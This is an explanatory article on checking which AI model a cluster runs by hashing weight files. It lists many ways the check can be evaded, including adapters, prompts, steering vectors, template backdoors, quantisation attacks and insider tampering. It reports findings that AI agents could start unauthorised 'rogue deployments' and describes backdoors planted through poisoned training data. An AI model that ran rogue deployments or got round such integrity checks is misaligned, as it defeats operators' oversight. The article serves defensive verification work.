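# Detecting an unauthorised AI model by hashing weight files from an independent trusted machine

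## Weights, hashes and the check in outline

Hashing weight files is a way to check which AI model a computing cluster holds. A separate computer that the operator trusts, and that does not depend on the cluster's software, reads the files containing the model and computes a short value, called a hash, from them. It then compares this hash with the one the operator recorded when approving the model. If someone has replaced or altered the approved model, the two hashes differ.

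Software publishers have long posted hashes so that users can check their downloads. Applying this method to AI models is part of technical AI governance, a newer field that develops tools for checking and enforcing rules about AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of model properties and of computing workloads among the field's open problems. A hash check covers a small part of both. It gives evidence about which model is present, but not about what the model can do or what people use it for.

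### Weights and weight files

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how they connect and what each one calculates. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that training sets. Architecture alone does not identify a model. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) lists the dimensions of 22 models, including Meta's Llama 2-7B and Alibaba's Qwen-7B, which both have 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads. Of the listed dimensions, only their vocabularies differ. They are different models mainly because training gave them different weights.

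A model's architecture and weights usually sit in separate files. When vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, starts up, it reads the architecture from a small configuration file and builds an empty structure in about a tenth of a second, whatever the model's size. It then copies in the weights, and Kabakibo and colleagues found that the time this takes grows in direct proportion to the model's size. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a model with 1.8 billion weights takes up 3.6 GB, and one with 70 billion takes up 140 GB. An operator might approve one 70-billion-weight model for a cluster of 1,000 servers, or hosts.

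Safetensors, designed by the company Hugging Face, is one common format for storing weights. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a file in this format contains a simple text header and raw numerical data but no executable content, so loading it cannot start a program. It replaces an older format, pickle, that lacked this protection. Hugging Face's documentation specifies that the first eight bytes give the length of the header, which follows them. The hash of such a file covers the model's numbers and nothing that could run by itself, but it also leaves out the program that reads and processes those numbers. Smaller files matter too, including the configuration file and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numerical form that the model processes. Operators therefore tend to use a manifest, a signed list of all of a model's files and their hashes.

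### From storage to accelerator

Before a host can compute with weights, it copies them into host memory from storage, which may be a drive in the host or a shared system on the network. The weights then cross an internal link to the memory of the accelerators, the specialised processors (usually GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. The tests in *PipeBoost* (2025) used accelerators with 40 GB of memory each. A 140 GB model would need at least four of these for its weights alone, so the file that the check treats as one object is split across several chips.

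This copying happens often, because a cloud service that starts instances on demand loads the weights again for each new one, as the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes. To save time, some systems start processing a request with the first layers while later layers are still loading. A hash of the whole file is complete only after the last byte, which is too late to check the weights before such a system starts computing. Hash trees ease this problem by authenticating a file block by block. The survey also covers systems that serve several variants of a model on shared GPUs using adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a common base model. The base weights can then match their hash even though an adapter has changed the model that answers requests.

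Host memory is usually much larger than accelerator memory, by a factor of 10.7 on the machine in *Efficient Function-as-a-Service for Large Language Models with TIDAL* (2025), and operators use the spare room to keep weights ready for the next start. The operating system also keeps a file's contents in memory automatically after the first read. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effect on a 16.38 GB model. Repeat reads ran at roughly 10 GB per second, whether the file was stored on a network system or a local drive, because the bytes came from host memory. After the experimenters cleared that memory, reads fell to 130 MB per second from the local drive and 34.7 MB per second from the network system.

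At those three speeds, reading 140 GB takes 14 seconds, 18 minutes and 67 minutes. These figures give only a rough idea of how long a check takes, because they come from one installation and fast solid-state drives are much faster than its local storage. The cached reads also matter for the check because an ordinary read request to a host may return a copy from memory without reading the disk.

### Hashes and signatures

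A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard choice, produces 256 bits (32 bytes) whether the input is a single word or a 140 GB file. Changing one bit anywhere in the file produces, in practice, an entirely different output. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the properties that make such a function useful for security, two of which matter here. In what follows, h(x) is the hash of a file x.

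- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′).
- Second-preimage resistance: given a particular file x, nobody can feasibly find a different file x′ with h(x′) = h(x).

An adversary who wants to pass off a file as an existing approved model must match that model's hash, which means defeating second-preimage resistance. An adversary who helped to produce the approved file has the easier task of finding a collision, because they can prepare a harmless version and a harmful one together and need only give both the same hash. For SHA-256, Dang puts the work of finding a collision at about 2^128 operations. The exponent is half the hash length because a match between any two files counts, and 2^128 files form about 2^255 pairs, each of which matches with a probability of 1 in 2^256. A second preimage takes between 2^201 and 2^256 operations,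 with the lower figure for the longest possible inputs. Even finding a collision is impractical, since a machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would need about ten trillion years to compute 2^128.

Anyone with a file can compute its hash, so a hash does not show who produced it. To show that a reference hash comes from the operator, the operator adds a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The operator signs the hash rather than the file because the hash is usually much smaller, which makes signing more efficient, as NIST explained in its 1995 hash standard. The signature can be no more secure than the hash function, because if two files share a hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

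Signatures are the less settled of the two tools at the end of 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators of national security systems to find and remove several older methods, including some widely used for signing software, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the algorithms at risk. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the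 public faces no immediate threat.

Those standards replace methods for signatures and key exchange, so the trouble probably lies there and not in hash functions. Hash functions belong to symmetric cryptography, a separate branch that doesn't use pairs of public and private keys. In July, Aumasson (2026) argued in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that language models pose little danger to that branch. He pointed to an Anthropic model that had improved an attack on seven of the ten rounds of the cipher AES but had found nothing stronger. This reassurance is indirect, because his argument predates the December disclosures and AES is not a hash function. An operator who sets up a check now has good reason to sign with a post-quantum method that is easy to replace.

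### Who might run an unauthorised model

An outside intruder may want to use expensive accelerators without paying for them, or to replace the approved model with an altered copy that gives its users different answers. An employee has fewer barriers to get past. An engineer who is allowed to deploy software can start an unapproved model, either maliciously or just to finish an experiment sooner. Tenants, the customers who rent part of a cluster, routinely bring their own software, and if it includes an unapproved model, they may only be breaching a contract.

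The fourth possibility is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own by running programs, which has access to the cluster for its work. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to loosen within months.

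Under METR's definition, a deployment is rogue if it lacks permission, whichever model its agents use. Agents that start extra copies of the approved model without permission would count as a rogue deployment, even though every weight file would still have the right hash. Hashing can expose a rogue deployment only if its agents run on other weights.

### The check on one cluster

The simplest form of the check begins on the day the model is approved. A trusted machine reads the 140 GB model once, computes its SHA-256 hash and stores the 32-byte result, called the reference hash, with the operator's signature. Later, perhaps every night, the checking machine connects to a host, reads the weight files there in full, computes their hash and compares it with the reference hash. If the two are equal, it records a match and goes on to the next host. If they differ, it alerts the operator, who has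 to find out why.

A hash that a host computes and reports itself cannot be trusted, because the reference hash is not secret. An adversary who controls the host's software can make it return the correct 32 bytes whatever file the host holds. The weights must therefore either be sent to the checking machine or be hashed on hardware in the host that the adversary does not control. Sending the weights moves far more data than sending hashes. For a thousand hosts, the hashes total 32 kB, whereas reading a separate copy from each host moves 140 TB, which takes nearly four hours over a single connection at 10 GB per second. Attestation, in which a host's hardware signs a report of measurements, attempts the second approach.

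### Six premises

A match directly establishes only that the bytes hashed on the checking machine are the same as the bytes behind the reference hash. The operator wants to conclude that only the approved model is running on the cluster, and that conclusion requires six further premises.

1. The hash settles which model it is. Otherwise a different file with the same hash passes as the approved model, or the approved model sets off a false alarm because someone saved it in another format.
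2. The reference hash is right. Otherwise every later check faithfully confirms the wrong model, for instance one that an adversary substituted before approval.
3. The checking machine is honest. Otherwise whoever controls it can make it report a match regardless of what it reads.
4. The bytes reach it unaltered. Otherwise software on the way can supply a clean copy of the approved file whenever the checking machine asks, and hide the file that is really there.
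5. The hashed file is what runs. Otherwise the approved file lies untouched in storage while the accelerators compute with other weights, which may have come from another file, from an adapter or from a swap in the time-of-check gap between the check and the loading.
6. Nothing else runs. Otherwise the approved model works as it should on 999 hosts while a second model runs on the last one, or beside the approved model on the same host.

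The conclusion depends on all six. An operator who is 95 per cent sure of each, and whose doubts about them are independent, can be only about 74 per cent sure that all six hold. An adversary needs to defeat only one, and the easiest target depends on who the adversary is. An employee who prepares models for approval is well placed to corrupt the reference hash. An intruder with full control of a host can interfere with what the checking machine reads, or with what the host loads afterwards. A tenant can start another model on a rented host that the check does not cover, without touching the approved files or the checking machine.

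## What a matching or differing hash says about which model it is

The first of the six premises is sound as cryptography, because nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an approved one. It is weaker as a claim about models, because "the same model" has at least three meanings and a hash can test for only one of them.

### Three senses of "the same model"

Two models are the same in bytes if their files are identical bit for bit. They are the same in behaviour if they give the same answers to the same inputs, or answers close enough that no user would mind the difference. They are the same in authorised use if the operator's permission covers both. That permission usually specifies the model and also who may run it, on which machines, for what purpose and with which safeguards.

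Identical bytes do not guarantee identical behaviour, because the weights are only one input to the calculation. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what an inspector must know to reproduce a model's output exactly. Besides the weights, the list includes the type of chip, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Most of these affect only how the hardware rounds numbers, so a practical definition of "same behaviour" has to allow some tolerance. Identical bytes also do not show that a model is authorised, since two people can run identical copies of a file, one with the operator's approval and one without.

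In the seven cases below, the second column compares the main weight file with its reference hash.

| Case | Hash | Behaviour | Is this the answer the operator wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changed bit | Differs | Usually the same | Yes, since the change may be deliberate |
| Same weights, split or saved differently | Differs | Same | No, it is a false alarm |
| Quantised copy | Differs | Nearly the same | Only if the operator has not approved that copy |
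| Fine-tuned copy | Differs | Different | Yes |
| Same weights plus an adapter | Matches | Different | No, the check misses a change |
| Same weights, different prompt, code or intervention | Matches | Different | No, the check misses a change |
| Approved weights, run without permission | Matches | Same | No, the check misses a violation |

### When the bytes differ

The effect of a single flipped bit on a model depends on which bit it is. Many models store each weight in bfloat16, a two-byte format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes a weight by at most 0.8 per cent, which nobody using a model with 70 billion weights would notice. Flipping the first bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36, which can ruin every answer. The hash differs in both cases, and it doesn't show how large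 the change is or where it occurred.

An operator should still want the alarm, because an adversary can alter a model's behaviour with small changes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) edited the numbers that represent one chosen word in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each edit was too small for any of their three statistical tests to flag, yet the edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two prompts and failed on a third. Ordinary performance tests may also miss malicious changes. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for tracing the origin of digital content, describes trojans (hidden malicious changes) that barely alter a model's accuracy. A hash exposes both kinds of change if they are made after approval.

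Saving the same weights in a different way can cause a false alarm. A 140 GB model usually comes as a set of smaller files, called shards, and moving the boundaries between them changes every shard's hash without changing the weights. A new version of a conversion tool can also change the hash. Liu and Tsai converted a published model into GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. They reproduced the published file bit for bit when they used the converter that the publisher had named. A newer converter produced identical weights but wrote different descriptive data into the header, which changes the file's hash.

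One remedy is to hash the weights instead of the files. The checking machine reads each tensor (a named array of weights), puts the tensors in a fixed order and hashes their names, shapes, number types and values. Re-sharding then doesn't change the hash. But this check leaves out the rest of the header, which in GGUF includes the chat template, the text pattern that wraps a user's message before it reaches the model. Liu and Tsai cite earlier work in which attackers planted a backdoor in the template without changing the weights. An operator who hashes tensors therefore needs a separate hash for everything else. Tensor hashes can still raise false alarms. In two of Liu and Tsai's rebuilds, different processors encoded blocks of all-zero weights as different bytes that represented the same numbers.

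### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, such as about four per weight instead of sixteen, which shrinks the 140 GB model to roughly 40 GB. The GGUF versions divide the weights into small blocks, each storing a shared scale and a short integer code for every weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives approximately the original weight. The quantised file's hash never matches the original's, so an operator who wants to run the smaller copy has to approve it as a separate file, and then ask whether it came from the approved original.

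The obvious test is to quantise the original again and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined how often an outsider could do this with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model weights. For 148 of them, an outsider could in principle obtain the source weights and the other input data. None recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the quantisation program.

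Liu and Tsai took four collections whose publisher had disclosed the other inputs and tried to rebuild two files from each. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced none of the four-bit files. They then added two missing details: the number format of each tensor, and whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step. With these, they could rebuild seven of the eight files exactly on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM processor. Fusing matters because a fused step rounds once where separate steps round twice. Near a tie, this can make the program choose a different scale for a block and so write different codes.

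Two honest people can therefore quantise the same weights with the same settings and get different hashes. In one 1.5-billion-weight model, the compiler setting affected 0.22 per cent of the weights. The two versions scored 10.750 and 10.744 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A mismatch like this is not evidence of tampering. But an operator who tolerates such differences may also miss an adversary's edits. Liu and Tsai estimated that a checker who did not know the build environment would have to tolerate about two million small edits among that model's 1.1 billion four-bit weights.

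A cluster operator can avoid most of this by quantising the model once, on a machine of known configuration, and recording the hash of the result. Liu and Tsai repeated a quantisation ten times with the same program on the same machine, and got identical files within each of the 16 configurations they tried. The operator should also test the quantised copy itself rather than rely on approval of the original. Liu and Tsai point to attacks in which someone prepares a full-precision model that behaves well until its user quantises it. Repeating the quantisation honestly would produce a matching hash, but the copy would still be harmful.

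Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, is an easier case because it changes both the weights and the behaviour, and the operator wants to know about it. However, a hash cannot show how closely two models are related. A copy trained for five more minutes and an unrelated model both simply fail to match. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) addresses this with a score for descent, computed from patterns in the weights and intended to survive common kinds of further training. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that samples a suspect model's weights and classifies it as a copy, a quantised copy, a fine-tune, a merger of several models or unrelated to any model in its database. Its results are statistical, and it reports only that the weights are "consistent with derivation" from a given model. This is useful after a hash fails to match, but too imprecise to replace the hash.

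### When the bytes match and the behaviour does not

An adapter that modifies a base model without changing its weight file can be very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 new numbers, totalling 26 bytes, on top of a Qwen model whose weights take up about 15 GB. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent.

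So few numbers can have this effect because the method spreads them over the whole model. For a weight matrix W it computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W itself, the P matrices are random but fixed, and only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ need training. Many matrices can share the same v. The file on disk still contains W, while the accelerators compute with W′.

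Morris and colleagues got the large gain only with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training the same 13 numbers on worked examples reached 83 per cent. They also suggest that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the adapter mainly brought out an existing skill. The experiment therefore does not show that 26 bytes can teach a model an arbitrary new skill. Still, a change of 15 percentage points is large enough to matter for the hash check, and a rule that flags only large unfamiliar files would miss the adapter that caused it. Someone can also load an adapter after the check has finished, which is part of the wider problem that weights can change between disk and memory.

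Other changes to a model's behaviour need no extra weights. A new system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each user's message, can make a cautious assistant careless. Inference code, the program that runs the model, controls which inputs reach the model and which outputs leave it. The code can also alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing a request. It commonly does this by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations towards or away from some trait.

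Anthropic provided a commercial example in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the original documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), the company would limit the model's usefulness for requests about developing frontier language models. It listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training small adapters) as possible methods, and said that users would not see them at work. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after researchers protested. The revised version sends such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

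A nightly hash of Fable's main weights could not have detected the hidden limits or their removal. The visible replacement raises a smaller version of this problem. Both models are approved and both files match, but the hashes do not show which model answered a given request.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a company could hide such interventions more easily than a change in training, because it could switch them on and off quickly and apply them to one group of users or a single person. Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, alongside their existing statements about the model.

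The equivalent step in hashing is to list more files in the manifest. The model-signing format of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, already lets one signature cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. An operator could add system prompts, chat templates, permitted adapters and the inference code, so that a changed prompt file would cause a mismatch. But a manifest covers only files, and a prompt can arrive over the network with each request. Every hash will also match if the approved code itself contains a rule for treating some users differently. Evidence about particular answers has to come from the answers themselves. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes one method, which accepts or rejects a claimed model identity based on how a coding agent acts.

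A matching hash also means that the model still has any fault, such as a backdoor, that it had when the operator approved it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour, including changes to its training data. The paper notes that poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, and cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

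### Approved weights without permission

The most serious gap in hash checking is that it cannot detect unauthorised use of a model whose weights, code and behaviour are all as approved. Suppose an engineer takes 100 of the cluster's 1,000 hosts at night and uses the approved 70-billion-weight model to write fraudulent emails. The checking machine still reads 1,000 correct files and records 1,000 matches. A rogue deployment of agents running on the approved weights would produce the same result.

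A matching hash doesn't show that a model is running in an authorised configuration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same underlying weights. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with safeguards that block risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It released Mythos, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. The two differed greatly on cybersecurity tasks because Fable's safeguards pass those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A hash of the weights would not detect someone running the Mythos configuration on a cluster approved only for Fable, even though this would break an important rule.

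Cankaya imagines an agreement between rival states that approves certain models and forbids certain uses. He thinks the hardest violation to catch would be a state secretly running an approved model for a forbidden use. He argues that a system able to detect this by re-running samples of the recorded computation could also detect unapproved models and secret training. But a check that finds unapproved weights may not help at all against misuse of approved ones.

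Part of the gap is easy to close. The operator can keep a list of approved host-and-hash pairs instead of one list of approved hashes for the whole cluster. The check then raises an alarm if the approved model appears on a host where it isn't approved to run. The operator can also compare the number of running copies with the number of approved jobs. Neither step helps if the engineer misuses a copy that is supposed to be running. Detecting that requires records of who sent which requests, and someone to judge what the requests were for. Cankaya likewise distinguishes looking up a model on an approved list, which is mechanical, from deciding whether its outputs reveal a forbidden use, which requires judgement.

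### Allowlists and blocklists

An operator can compare hashes with an allowlist of approved files and flag everything else, or with a blocklist of known bad files and let everything else pass. Blocklists suit some jobs, such as finding exact copies of a known virus, but they are almost useless against a person who wants to run a forbidden model.

A 140 GB file has about 1.1 trillion bits, and flipping any one of them changes the file's hash. Most of the resulting copies would work as well as the original. The adversary can also change the hash without touching the weights, by editing a word in the header's descriptive text. No blocklist can hold every variant, and the operator cannot list a variant before seeing it. An altered copy still fails an allowlist check, because the operator has not approved it.

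A blocklist could use a looser kind of hash that gives similar values for similar models. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) proposes one for image-recognition networks, built from statistics of their layers. Its designers encrypt the hash with a secret key because, they warn, an adversary could otherwise estimate it and fine-tune a stolen copy until the copy no longer resembled the original by this measure but still performed much like it. Similarity hashes therefore lack the main strength of SHA-256, which is that an adversary who knows everything about the method still can't defeat it.

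An allowlist takes more work to maintain than a blocklist. Every update, conversion and quantised copy needs approval before it is deployed, and a forgotten entry sets off alarms across the cluster. This is a modest burden for a cluster that runs one or a few models. On a research cluster where staff produce new weights every hour, the operator would need to register each training run's output automatically, and the check would then be only as strict as the registration rule. A short blocklist is still worth keeping beside the allowlist, because a match on it identifies the file as a particular forbidden model, whereas a miss on the allowlist shows only that the file is unfamiliar.

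### What a mismatch means

A mismatch proves that the checking machine hashed different bytes from those used to compute the reference hash. Someone may have tampered with the file. But an engineer may also have installed a legitimate update before anyone added its hash to the list, a disk may have corrupted a block, or the checking program may have read the wrong file or stopped early.

A failed hash does not show whether the cause was attempted evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a software mistake. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If the inspecting side treats every error as a deliberate breach, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement, but if it accepts malfunction as an excuse, cheats will claim that their hashes failed because of a malfunction.

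On the example cluster, nightly checks of 1,000 hosts come to 365,000 checks a year. If one in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, the operator sees about 36 harmless mismatches a year. If an adversary also alters one file that year, only about one mismatch in 37 comes from an attack. Staff who have traced 20 mismatches in a row to bad disks will probably expect the next one to have the same cause.

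Deniability weakens deterrence as well as detection. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that adversaries who want to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection, p, times the penalty for being caught, C, exceeds the expected gain, G. Deniability in effect adds a third factor, the chance q that an investigation ends in blame, so the condition becomes pqC > G. If a check catches 90 per cent of cheats but only a tenth of those are blamed, the expected penalty is 0.09C. Even if better hashing caught every cheat, that would rise only to 0.1C, whereas better investigation could raise it tenfold.

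Cankaya says the system's builders should test it before it goes into use to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He says the two sides should also agree in advance on a series of steps, each with more disclosure and closer investigation than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. He does not say what the steps should be, which he regards as partly a political question, and he asks readers what AI inspectors could learn from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

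He is more definite about what should count as a failure. In his design, the inspected side commits to hashes of its records and must later produce the records on demand. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, that side fails outright. If the record matches but re-running the computation gives a different output, an investigation follows, because the cause may be technical. He also wants to limit the number of faults either side may cause, since a party could trigger them on purpose to leak information.

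An operator checking its own cluster has an easier task than a treaty inspector, because nothing on the cluster has to be kept secret from it and it holds a good copy of the approved file. It could grade its investigation as follows.

1. Read the file again. If the second hash matches the reference, the first reading was probably at fault, although an adversary may have put the right file back. If the two readings give two different wrong hashes, the likely causes are failing hardware or a file that something is still writing. The same wrong hash twice points to a stable change on the disk.
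2. Compare hosts and records. The same new hash on 300 hosts after a planned release suggests an update that nobody registered. A new hash on one host, with no release to explain it, deserves more suspicion.
3. Take the host out of service, preserve the file and compare it with the approved copy. A single flipped bit or one unreadable block looks like decay. Small changes spread across most of the weights look like fine-tuning, and a lineage tool can help if nothing lines up.
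4. Find out who or what wrote the file, from access logs stored outside the host and from the people involved.

Copying the approved file over the bad one clears the alarm in minutes but destroys the best evidence of what happened. Staff will be tempted to do this and skip the third step. Even a careful comparison can leave doubt, because an adversary who knows the procedure can make a deliberate change look like a damaged block. The operator should count the mismatches judged harmless on each host and look more closely at any host or employee with unusually many.

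## Making and signing the reference hashes

If the reference hash is wrong, the nightly check can report a match on all 1,000 hosts while they all hold the wrong model. The second premise, that the reference is right, depends on when the operator takes the hash, who signs it and how well they guard the means of signing. It also depends on what the operator does with the reference after withdrawing a model.

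### From finished weights to a signed manifest

The best time to hash a model is the moment training ends. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible because a malicious insider could change the weights between training and release. It also describes a second signature at release as useful. If both signatures cover the same hashes, nobody altered the files in between.

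The procedure has four steps.

1. Hash each file as the training system writes it.
2. List the path and hash of every file in a manifest.
3. Put the manifest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that two people listing the same files produce the same bytes. Then sign it. The hash of this manifest can serve as a short name for the whole model.
4. Record the signed manifest in an append-only log, a list that its keeper can extend but cannot secretly edit.

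Hashing a file while writing it to disk adds little time, whereas hashing it afterwards is slow because the machine has to read it back from disk. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that computing a SHA-256 hash during a 140 GB download added less than 0.1 per cent to the download time. Hashing the same data after the download increased the total time from 37 minutes to 57.

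The manifest should cover the whole release, not only the weights. Otherwise it cannot stop attacks through templates and metadata files like the one in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). Exclusions also need review, because a long list of them gives an adversary somewhere to put an unchecked file. The standard signing library can skip chosen paths, and IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models use this option to skip two harmless items left by a version-control program. The checking machine should also treat any file not listed in the manifest as a mismatch.

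### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

The main standard for such manifests is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the list of hashes, optional notes and one digital signature over the whole manifest. This file is stored beside the model, so signing does not change the model. The signer may use a company's existing certificates, a bare key or Sigstore, which is a set of services for signing software without long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, the accompanying library can hash whole files or pieces of files but not yet tensors. If the same weights are split into files differently, they therefore need a new manifest.

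Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how keyless signing works for a model. The developer, or the training system itself, proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, and the signer stores a proof of that entry with the model. Anyone can check the proof later, even after the certificate expires.

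The log's main purpose is to expose misuse, since an insider who signs a bad model in the company's name leaves a permanent public record. It does not stop anyone from signing two models under the same identity, and both signatures would pass verification until somebody noticed the extra entry. Google, which helped to build the library, therefore seems to overstate the protection when it says that the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different users receive different models under one name. The project's instructions tell signers to monitor the log for their identity to catch what Sigstore calls "unexpected signing events", and an operator who never reads the log gets little from it.

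A public log does not suit every cluster. Sigstore users interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) praised the log but also worried about it, partly because it does not work on networks cut off from the internet. One security engineer doubted that the public service could handle the number of signatures a large company needs. An operator can run an internal log instead, but then the people who might want to falsify the record may also control it. One safeguard is to send a hash of the whole log to an outside auditor every day, so that later edits to older entries would be detectable.

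Adoption is further along among publishers than among users. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue. Google recommends Sigstore as the default and has tried it on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes that prototype, in which Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, under the uploader's identity. NVIDIA signs just before publication and the Kaggle prototype signed during it, so neither signature would reveal a change made between training and release. On the receiving side, Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to set up verification by hand.

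### A hash tree for 140 GB

With a single hash of a 140 GB file, the checking machine can't detect a mismatch until it has read the whole file, and a mismatch doesn't show where the files differ. A hash tree solves both problems. The construction below follows *Implement dm-verity*, the Android Open Source Project's guide to a Linux feature that checks every disk read against such a tree.

Divide the file into blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes). A 140 GB file gives 34,179,688 blocks, which are the leaves of the tree. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each block and pack the hashes into 4 KB hash blocks. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a hash block holds 128 of them. Then hash each hash block and pack the results into a smaller set of hash blocks. Repeat until one block is left, padding any partly filled block with zeroes.

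| Level | Hashes to store | 4 KB hash blocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,179,688 | 267,029 |
| 2 | 267,029 | 2,087 |
| 3 | 2,087 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 1 |

The hash of the single block at level 4 is the root hash, and the operator signs it. The tree has 269,134 hash blocks, which take up 1.1 GB, or 0.8 per cent of the model's size. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside trusted execution environments, measured the same overhead. Packaging a 183 GB model and building its tree took the company about four minutes.

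The Android recipe also mixes a random value, called a salt, into every hash. Changing the salt or block size changes a file's root hash, so the manifest should record both. Keeping the ordinary SHA-256 hash in the manifest is also useful, since most other tools use it.

For example, the checking machine can verify block 20,000,077 (counting from zero) while holding only the signed root hash. The host supplies the data block and four hash blocks, one from each level, about 20 KB in total.

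1. Hash the data block. The result must equal entry 77 in hash block 156,250 of level 1.
2. Hash that hash block. The result must equal entry 90 in hash block 1,220 of level 2.
3. Hash that one. The result must equal entry 68 in hash block 9 of level 3.
4. Hash that one. The result must equal entry 9 in the single block of level 4.
5. Hash the level 4 block. The result must equal the signed root hash.

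An untrusted host can supply the hash blocks. An adversary who changes a data block must also change its entry at level 1, which changes the hash of that hash block, and so on up to the root. To avoid changing the root, the adversary would have to find a second preimage for SHA-256 somewhere along the path. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the root needs protection from outside the tree because there is no hash above it to verify it.

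A tree also reduces the computation needed for updates, since changing one data block means recomputing four hash blocks and signing a new root. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), which proposes hashing on accelerators, argues for this kind of partial re-measurement when fine-tuning changes only some of the weights.

### When a few blocks are enough

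Each block can be verified separately, so the checking machine can read a random sample instead of the whole file. If a fraction f of the blocks differ from the approved version and the machine reads k blocks, the chance that it misses every altered block is about (1 − f)^k.

A completely different model differs in nearly every block. Even if one block in a hundred matched, checking three random blocks would miss the swap only once in a million checks. Fine-tuned copies are almost as easy to catch. A 4 KB block holds 2,048 two-byte weights, so if further training changed just one weight in a thousand, scattered evenly, about 87 per cent of the blocks would differ. Checking ten random blocks would then miss the change about once in 800 million checks.

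Detecting smaller changes requires larger samples. If an adversary has altered 0.1 per cent of the blocks, sampling about 4,600 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one altered block. The sampled blocks and their hash blocks total about 45 MB. Checking all 1,000 hosts this way transfers 45 GB instead of 140 TB. At 10 GB per second, that takes under five seconds instead of nearly four hours, though random reads from a busy disk would slow it down somewhat.

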